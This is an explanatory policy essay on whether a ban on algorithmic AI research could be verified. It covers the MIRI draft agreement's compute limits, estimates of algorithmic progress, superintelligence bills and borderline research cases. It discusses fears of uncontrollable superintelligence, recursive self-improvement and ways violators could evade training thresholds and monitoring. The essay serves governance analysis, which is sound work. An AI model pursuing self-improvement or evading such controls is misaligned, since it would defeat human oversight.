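# Verifying a Ban on Algorithmic AI Research

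## What a blanket ban on AI development covers

A ban on algorithmic AI research would make it illegal to look for better methods of building AI systems. It is one of a wider set of proposals to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that people could not control such a system, and some expect that building one with current techniques would cause human extinction. So far these bans exist only as drafts, bills and petitions. A government that took one seriously would want to check that its rivals were complying, and to do that it would first need to know what the ban forbids.

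### What goes into an AI system

Progress in AI comes mostly from computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Data is the text, images and other material from which a system learns. Algorithms are the methods, such as the layout of the neural network, the procedure that adjusts it during learning and the way engineers divide the work among chips. Algorithmic progress means that better methods let a system reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to address all three inputs, since gains in one can offset a restriction on another.

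AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network performs well. Inference runs the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question, without changing the parameters. A ban on development can therefore stop people from training new models while still letting them use existing ones.

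Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Engineers often measure hardware speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A few fast chips and many slow ones can add up to the same number of H100-equivalents.

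### Stopping by default or at a trigger

A blanket development ban forbids developing AI beyond a set level by default, and stays in force until the parties agree that certain conditions hold. A company or government can instead make a conditional promise to stop only once something alarming shows up. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office dated 3 September 2026, quotes several conditional promises: Meta's to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development", and a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outgrew its safeguards. Work continues under such a promise until somebody detects the danger, so the promise depends heavily on the test and on the honesty of whoever runs it.

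*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the fullest argument for not waiting. It points out that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a halt that waits for one may come too late. Once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which is much more invasive. The same goes for a model that can automate a large part of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Delay also spreads more chips around the world and gives governments more time to build secret facilities.

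A ban that stops AI development by default also stops work that would have done no harm. The MIRI team concedes this, along with costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. It still supports the ban because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and it considers even that unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who expects clear warning signs well before the danger, has good reason to prefer a trigger.

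### The MIRI draft agreement

The team's draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for a blanket ban. The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that could later admit other states. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It also estimates that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold only until another country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in all other countries by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by using economic sanctions as pressure.

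The agreement has two pillars, one for chips and training and the other for research. The training rules depend on the total computation in a run:

| Total computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the run | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
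| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, are both above the ban line. New training would have to stay below what companies were already doing in 2025. The stricter ceiling in the table's last row keeps developers from getting around the ban by continuing to improve a strong model from before the agreement. Operations are counted at their 16-bit equivalent or their actual number, whichever is higher, so switching to lower-precision numbers that a chip handles faster doesn't reduce the count.

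Under the hardware rule, nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work on a job together, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. The table's right-hand column, calculated by simple division, shows how the chip rule supports the training rule. The largest unmonitored cluster would need two years at its theoretical peak to reach 10^24 FLOP, and real runs fall well short of the peak. The chip rule gives much less support at lower compute levels, because the same sixteen chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two. Enforcing the duty to seek approval would then depend on the developer's honesty or on evidence from somewhere other than a monitored site.

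The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that ability, the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to establish the size of a training run and whether it was approved, but not what the developer intended.

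The agreement needs a second pillar, restrictions on research, because a limit on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. This pillar would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would undermine the monitoring (forbidden research). Work close to the line (controlled research) would stay legal as long as researchers declared it and accepted monitoring. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt. Both pillars apply to runs in the middle band of the table, where developers could use only methods from an approved list. A new method in one of those runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

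The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such an agreement, so they also describe a staged version that begins with transparency measures. Their proposal lets countries keep existing chips so that today's AI can stay in use, and they accept that a country that abandoned the agreement would therefore already have the hardware it needed. If every country had dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

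### Proposals that ban the product

Other proposals target superintelligence itself and have much less to do with research. In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people began signing a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In form this is a blanket ban with conditions for lifting it, but it sets no compute threshold and lists no research topics, so others would have to draft the actual rules.

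In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, included any AI that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The release for the introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity.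 The change matters because one could argue that the chatbots of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is much harder to argue that they exceed them in most domains.

The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Neither official summary mentions research into algorithms by human scientists or defines the development that the pause would stop. The bill comes closest to covering research when AI systems do it. Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own, stronger successors without human involvement, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Associated Press considered the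 bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it remained in committee in early November 2026.

The British counterpart is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, which an individual member brings forward rather than the government. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day that ministers would not support the bill, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Private member's bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

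ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows how much the word "develop" can cover. In a copy from May 2026, the bill would make it a crime to do anything designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, or to act with reckless disregard of that risk. Facilitation includes work designed to materially improve an AI system's ability to, for example, mount cyberattacks or manipulate people. It also includes "automated AI research and development", where an AI system shapes the agenda or methods of research and no person has approved them before each material stage. Individuals could go to prison for life, and courts would have to order the destruction of the models, code and algorithms involved, except what they needed as evidence.

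The draft contains no offence that refers to a human scientist devising a better training algorithm. She might still be guilty if she meant the work to help someone build a superintelligence, or if she ignored a substantial risk that it would. If she were charged with intent, she could not defend herself by showing that the work was secondary to research for other purposes. The government could also add research objectives to the prohibited list by regulation. As the draft stands, though, an experiment's legality could depend on whether a person or a machine chose it, and an inspector would struggle to find that out afterwards.

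### Verification and the possible violators

Police and courts can enforce a national law, but under an international ban each government would also need verification, which means gathering evidence to give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Most of this work would fall to a verification body, an international staff that collects declarations, inspects sites and reports to the parties. In the MIRI draft this is the Coalition Technical Body, but the United States and China would keep gathering their own intelligence, since each would assume that the other was hiding chips. Laboratories and chips that the verification body knows of and can check are called declared, and those hidden from it are called undeclared.

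Scher considers three kinds of violator, each of which would pose different problems for the verification body. A secret state project would be something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with expert security and perhaps hidden data centres, and the main difficulty would be discovering that it existed. Inspectors would already know where to find an established laboratory such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. These companies are highly skilled and generally obey the law, and they could still run their existing models for customers after an agreement, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

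Lone academics and small groups have few resources and may act out of ideological conviction. If they make progress, Scher expects it to come slowly and with contributions from many people, or through a new paradigm. A new paradigm is the more worrying possibility, because a small group that found one might never need a cluster large enough to come under the chip rule. The MIRI team thinks approaches other than today's deep learning would probably need far less computing power.

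## Is a limit on computing power enough?

A government that wants to stop AI development should first ask whether limiting chips and training runs would be enough. If it were, researchers could go on working and publishing as before, and the verification body would only have to count chips and inspect data centres. Nobody would need to define forbidden research or question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research as well, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

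They did so because algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed limit on computing power. How soon the limit became too loose would depend on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and on whether that progress would continue if nobody could use more than a few chips. Researchers have studied both questions, and their results conflict.

### How a fixed limit weakens

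Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need 731 days at full speed to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by r each year, then after n years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 731 / r^n days.

Scher and colleagues take r to be about 3. The run then takes 244 days after one year, 81 after two, 27 after three and 9 after four. If r is 6, it takes 122 days after one year, 20 after two, a little over 3 after three and about half a day after four. Inspectors would have two years to find a hidden cluster at the start of the agreement, but only days or hours after four years.

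A violator could also keep the chips running for the full two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one operation with the methods of year four achieves as much as 81 with the original ones, so 10^24 FLOP would give the same result as about 8 × 10^25 FLOP did at the start. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the frontier training runs of 2025 at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. On these assumptions, a hidden cluster that cost half a million dollars could produce a model about as capable as the leading ones of 2025.

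The calculation assumes steady progress, and a sudden jump would be worse for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A second invention of that size would shorten the 731-day run to 102 days as soon as somebody used it. The parties could see their limit weakening under steady progress, but a jump might come with little warning.

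### Lowering the limit to keep up

Instead of restricting research, the parties could lower the limit as methods improved. The draft already has a procedure for this. The head of the technical body can change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could refuse approval.

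To keep the original two-year margin at the threefold rate, the parties would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. At the sixfold rate, the limit would drop below one H100 during the second year and reach 0.07 after three. A machine at that limit would be slower than the one Google researchers used to develop the transformer in 2017, which had eight older chips.

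The training thresholds would have to fall too. After three years at the threefold rate, training above 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would be banned, and developers would need approval for anything above 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The experiments for FlashAttention, a 2022 academic project that made transformers run faster, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP by Barnett's count, which is more than the approval threshold.

Each time the limit fell, it would cover more people whom the original rule was meant to leave alone. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a limit of one chip would reach small companies and university groups. Scher and colleagues expect home computers to eventually become dangerous if progress continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and consider it morally undesirable to try. A falling limit might still be cheaper than monitoring researchers for the first year or two, but at the threefold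 rate it would soon need far more intrusive inspections than those in the draft.

### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, but not post-training, the later phase in which developers adapt the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

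In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure. Ho's group at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked with two researchers from Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model, C. They assumed that C = k × ln F + b, where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods.

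To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three Llama generations. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). This figure includes any gain in test scores that didn't come from more training compute, such as gains from better data or training in reasoning.

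The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k rests on only four models per generation. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a rate of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give about 20. The second rate is higher because extra compute seems to have added little capability to the Llama 3.1 models, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale of training, because they lacked the data to check.

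Other estimates are both lower and higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review by economists and AI researchers of how AI might speed up its own development, reports that the Gundlach group's rate for small models is only about 1.5-fold a year. For the whole development process, including post-training, the review lists estimates of 3.5-fold a year from Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and tenfold from Ho (2026).

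The table applies some of these rates to the sixteen-chip example. Its last two columns are calculated from the draft's numbers.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Time for the 731-day run after four years | Chip limit needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pre-training | 1.5-fold | 144 days | 4.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pre-training | 2.1-fold | 38 days | 1.7 |
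| 2024 study | Pre-training | 3-fold | 9 days | 0.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models | 6-fold | 14 hours | 0.07 |
| Ho's 2026 estimate | Whole development process | 10-fold | Under 2 hours | 0.02 |

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects when a fixed limit fails more than whether it fails. At 1.5-fold a year, the run takes eleven years instead of four to shrink to nine days. The extra seven years are useful for a short pause but not enough for a halt of several decades.

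All of these rates come from years when companies were buying as many chips as they could. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A ban would end that growth and might also slow algorithmic progress, either because researchers need chips for experiments or because the methods they find work well only in large training runs.

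### Finding better methods with few chips

Barnett, a MIRI researcher who also worked on the draft agreement, tried to find out how much compute it takes to discover a better method. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they built on. He chose methods already in use because a paper can be widely cited without anyone adopting its idea.

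For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those in side experiments that tested one component at a time. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. He got some figures from the researchers themselves, and in other cases found too little information to make an estimate.

The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could repeat them all in about 42 minutes. The total is 1/250 of the computation in the smallest training run that needs approval under the MIRI draft.

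Some innovations, such as ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model's memory among many chips, need fast hardware but almost no computation. ZeRO's developers didn't have to train a whole model to show that it worked, because it does the same mathematics more efficiently, but they needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s to test it at a realistic size. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation, so a cap on total FLOP would barely affect that kind of work, while a cap on cluster size might stop it.

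Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them, and the MIRI draft permits clusters twice that size. A cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thought the same of American export controls on AI chips, since rival states probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

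A cap on computing power would slow companies more than Barnett's results suggest if they needed many failed attempts and large confirming runs to find and trust these 36 methods. Barnett counted only published experiments, and researchers may have used far more compute on failed attempts. He also counted only the paper that introduced each method. A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and finding out can take much more compute than the discovery did.

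Other gaps in Barnett's study could make a cap look more effective than it is. The researchers whose work he studied had plenty of chips and little reason to save compute. Under a strict cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. He left out post-training, which has usually needed less compute than pre-training, although companies spend more and more on it. He also had no data on methods that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret, and those could have needed either more compute or less.

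The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing. Among those that used a measurable amount, total operations rose 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. Falling chip prices explain only part of this, because performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical new method would come from a laboratory with about 1,000 H100s, more than sixty times the draft's limit. But the trend doesn't show that researchers needed all this hardware, because laboratories that bought more chips may have run larger experiments simply because they could.

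Barnett also counted every innovation equally. If most progress came from a few innovations, a cap that allowed half of all innovations could have allowed nearly all of the progress or very little. He suggests a future study measure how much compute each innovation saved. Gundlach and colleagues have estimated this for several of the best-known ones.

### Improvements that need large training runs

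Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced individual parts with older versions, such as an earlier activation function, position encoding or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). They then compared how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

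Most of the gains were small. The newer activation function saved about 17%, and the newer way of encoding word positions about 44%, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. A modern optimiser gave a nearly twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. When the team reversed four of the changes together, the loss was between 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold, depending on how they measured it, which was less than the 3.4-fold predicted by multiplying the four separate results. Together, all the improvements that seemed to work equally well at any scale came to less than tenfold. Other studies suggest about another tenfold from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Combined, these gains fall far short of 22,000-fold.

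The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, was also scale-dependent.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team took as the size of leading training runs in 2023, the results suggest that the switch to transformers reduced the computing power needed 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, and improvements that work at any scale 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The team suggests that better data or many small innovations might explain the remaining gap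 of about 6.5-fold between 3,360 and 22,000.

The finding also affects how to interpret historical rates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company uses the same type of transformer every year and only increases its compute. Its models would appear to gain about 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with a standard transformer. Some past progress of this kind came from growing compute, so a ban that stopped compute growth would also stop that part of the progress.

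On this evidence the sixteen-chip example looks less alarming. If researchers under a ban found only improvements that work at any scale, and found as many in four years as Gundlach and colleagues measured from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be less than tenfold. The 731-day run would still take more than 73 days, rather than 9. This assumes very fast discovery. At the 1.5-fold annual rate, which also counts gains from data and other sources but averages all the gains over the whole period, the run would take about 144 days.

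However, a sixteen-chip cluster could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under ten days, and in this study the transformer's advantage was already 352-fold at that size. Another improvement like the transformer would greatly help the owner of a hidden cluster. Scale dependence protects a compute limit only if the next big improvement starts to help at sizes that sixteen chips cannot reach in a reasonable time, and nobody knows whether it will.

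A cap might not prevent researchers from discovering a scale-dependent improvement either. The transformer was the largest gain in the study, and its inventors needed less than a tenth of one H100's computing speed. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent improvements can look unimpressive in small experiments, and that some might even perform worse there. Researchers with few chips could therefore find such an improvement and discard it.

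The results extrapolate trends from small models to vastly larger training runs, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. The team says that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects how performance improves with scale. A 2021 study of speech models found that transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference between transformers and a mixture of the two. The analysis also stops in 2023, before companies began to train reasoning models. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg estimate that the shift to these models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models also use more compute to answer each question.

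### Whether research would adapt

Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and colleagues accept the evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones, and they use two simple models to show what follows from it. In the usual model, capability C is the quality of the algorithms A multiplied by the training compute T, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A again to 20 adds nothing. If the second model is right, a compute limit would be close to sufficient, because once A reached T, better algorithms would not raise capability without more compute.

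They then suggest another explanation for the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Companies that planned to train much larger models every year had more reason to look for methods that would work well in those models than for methods that helped only a sixteen-chip cluster. A ban would change that incentive. Barnett similarly expects strict caps to push researchers towards innovations that need less compute to develop and are more useful for small systems.

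If this is right, the inventions of 2012 to 2023, made while compute was growing, are a poor guide to what researchers would discover during a ban, and the 73-day and 144-day figures are too optimistic. Nobody has tested how far research would shift. Cunningham and colleagues leave this response to incentives out of their model and list it as future work.

One result suggests that progress on small models can be fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, much closer to the threefold rate than to the 1.5-fold rate, at a scale far below today's largest runs. Some of these gains may have come from methods that companies first developed for larger models, and a ban would end that source of progress.

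However, a strict limit on chips would probably slow companies' research, because they use most of their compute for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its products and about 90% for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chinese companies appear to have divided theirs similarly. Companies would be unlikely to use so much compute on experiments unless they expected to learn from them. How much a limit slowed research would depend on whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. AI systems that do research could add more labour, using chips that a ban on training leaves in service.

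The evidence supports using a compute limit but not relying on it alone for decades. The limit could work for several years if small models improve slowly and researchers don't adapt, but for much less time if either assumption fails. A government that wanted a pause of two or three years could reasonably accept that risk and leave research alone, especially if it was prepared to lower the limit. The MIRI team wants a much longer halt, which makes the case for restricting research too much stronger.

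### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most useful test would train models with the methods of several different years at several scales, and measure how much compute each new method saved at each scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such estimates, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to produce them. For a ban, the range that matters most is roughly 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, because a hidden cluster of the permitted size could reach it. If the latest methods save as much compute in that range as in the largest runs, scale dependence does little to protect a compute limit. If the savings mostly disappear below 10^24 FLOP, the limit would stay effective longer than the threefold rate suggests.

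Researchers could also test directly how much they depend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more experimental compute, then compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they suggest instead surveying managers on how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A survey would be quick, but managers who want more chips have a reason to say that chips matter. An experiment that reduced a team's compute to sixteen chips for a year would come closer to the conditions of a ban.

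Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about how much compute they use on failed experiments and extending his list to post-training and to methods for training one model across distant computers. Compute figures for new models would also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain. The published rates therefore describe the period before reasoning models better than the years since. The companies have the missing figures and could release many of them without revealing how their methods work.

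## Drawing the line between permitted and forbidden research

A government that restricts research as well as computing power has to say which research it means, and inspectors can check a rule only as precisely as it is defined. Inspectors who read the same chip logs should arrive at the same number of operations, but they may disagree about whether a paper on a training method brings superintelligence any closer. Scher and colleagues defend their training limits by citing the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and they point out that such caps prevent disputes over the interpretation of words. But Article VIII, their rule on research, sets no numerical limit of its own.

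The treaty on biological weapons bans development without naming research, so it avoids having to separate permitted research from forbidden research. A ban on algorithmic research has to draw that line. More precise wording has been slow to appear. Scher's 2026 paper on verification leaves the question of what to forbid out of scope, and none of the titles listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog, as of its latest post on 9 September 2026, is about it.

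### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop such systems
- decentralised training methods that would let somebody develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to get around the FLOP thresholds
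- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better training methods are on the list because they raise capability even when compute stays the same. The other items are there mainly because they would make inspection harder. Decentralised training could spread one large run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. Chips are traceable because production is concentrated in a few companies, and new ways of making chips could end that concentration. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so it is easier to hide.

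The items on chips are not limited by words like "significantly", so any advance counts. The draft concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so an engineer who improved the production of phone processors might fall under Article VIII. When Scher and colleagues announced the draft, they hoped that the restrictions would barely affect fields outside AI. That hope looks weakest for chips, since they estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people.

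The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The exemption holds only while the work doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, whatever the project's stated purpose.

The Research Controls division of the verification body decides whether research in one of the four categories is controlled or forbidden. Each government must monitor controlled research on its territory and make it available to the division for review, and must prevent forbidden research. Article VIII gives no examples of either class, so a researcher with a slightly better way of encoding word positions could not tell from the text whether her work was controlled or forbidden.

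Governments must also not assist forbidden research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, by supplying controlled tools or chips, or by arranging collaborations. The prohibition is this broad so that nobody can evade it by dividing a project between countries. If a company in one country hired a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop its part. The article doesn't say whether "teaching" includes methods that were public before the agreement. Many of those would presumably be on the list of approved training methods, so a ban on teaching them would make little sense.

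*Article VIII*, an undated version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much broader. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or makes its development, deployment or use more efficient. It also covers all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning and has no exemption for applications. The two versions share a structure and most of their headings but differ on several of the cases below.

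### Hard cases

The verdicts here are based on the wording of the November 2025 draft. Where that wording would allow research to be classed as either controlled or forbidden, they are based on the draft's stated aim of keeping the restrictions as narrow as possible without letting general capability rise.

A hospital research group trains a network to find tumours in scans and in the process devises a new optimiser that needs only half the usual training. The tumour model is legal because diagnosis is one of the draft's exempt applications. The optimiser is controlled at first, and becomes forbidden if it turns out to work as well on general models, which it may, since it adjusts parameters in the same way whatever the network is learning. Halving the compute is equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold annual rate, but it is unclear whether that counts as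 a dramatic cut because the draft gives no number. Testing the optimiser on a language model would require the kind of experiment that Article VIII is meant to prevent, so the verification body would have to run it or license someone else to. The group could meanwhile report its discovery through the secure channel for accidental findings that Article IX requires each country to set up.

Engineers often compress a finished model, for instance by storing its parameters in fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The wording of Article VIII permits this, because it covers training methods and the compute needed for development. But the draft's notes on the article include inference among the areas where algorithmic progress must stop, and the website's version expressly covers cheaper use. There is a practical reason to follow the notes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model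 by trial and error, requires the model to produce a great many answers, so a method that makes answers cheaper also makes training cheaper. It makes sense to class compression as controlled, which would let companies go on compressing the products they already sell while the division reviewed new techniques.

Whether an improvement in training data is permitted depends on whether it comes from a new method or only from new data. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes the selection and generation of data, so a new procedure for choosing or producing training text is forbidden if the gain is large. A publisher may still digitise its old textbooks, because this only creates a collection of text. Inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart, because an improvement may be spread over millions of documents, making it harder to find than a new algorithm in code. Scher suggests rules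 that are easier to check, such as limits on the share of AI-generated text, on which models may generate it, or on the subjects it covers.

The clearest gap is software that lets an existing model act for longer by giving it tools, a record of its earlier steps and repeated chances to check its work. This is legal because the software trains nothing, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet Scher and colleagues name inventions that make much better use of inference as a major risk to the agreement. Exempting prompting is reasonable, since a rule against it would cover every office worker who writes instructions for a chatbot. A narrower rule could control software that extends how long a model can act only when its purpose is to let the model do AI research.

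Article VIII has no exemption for alignment research, even though the halt is supposed to end when that research succeeds. An interpretability team, which studies what happens inside trained networks, might find out why a model loses track of long arguments and then correct the fault. Studying the model is legal, but changing it is controlled because the change may raise general capability. If the team turned its correction into a training method that made models significantly more capable, the method would be forbidden whatever the team's motive, since the rule depends on a method's effect. Some useful safety work would therefore stop unless the parties allowed it inside closed facilities.

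When a paper is purely mathematical, such as a proof about how quickly a class of optimisation procedures converges, inspectors have only the paper to examine. Most such work is legal because a theorem alone rarely amounts to a material advance. But the draft doesn't exempt theory, and a complete exemption would be unwise because a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed negligible computation. A paper is forbidden when an engineer could turn its result directly into a much better training method.

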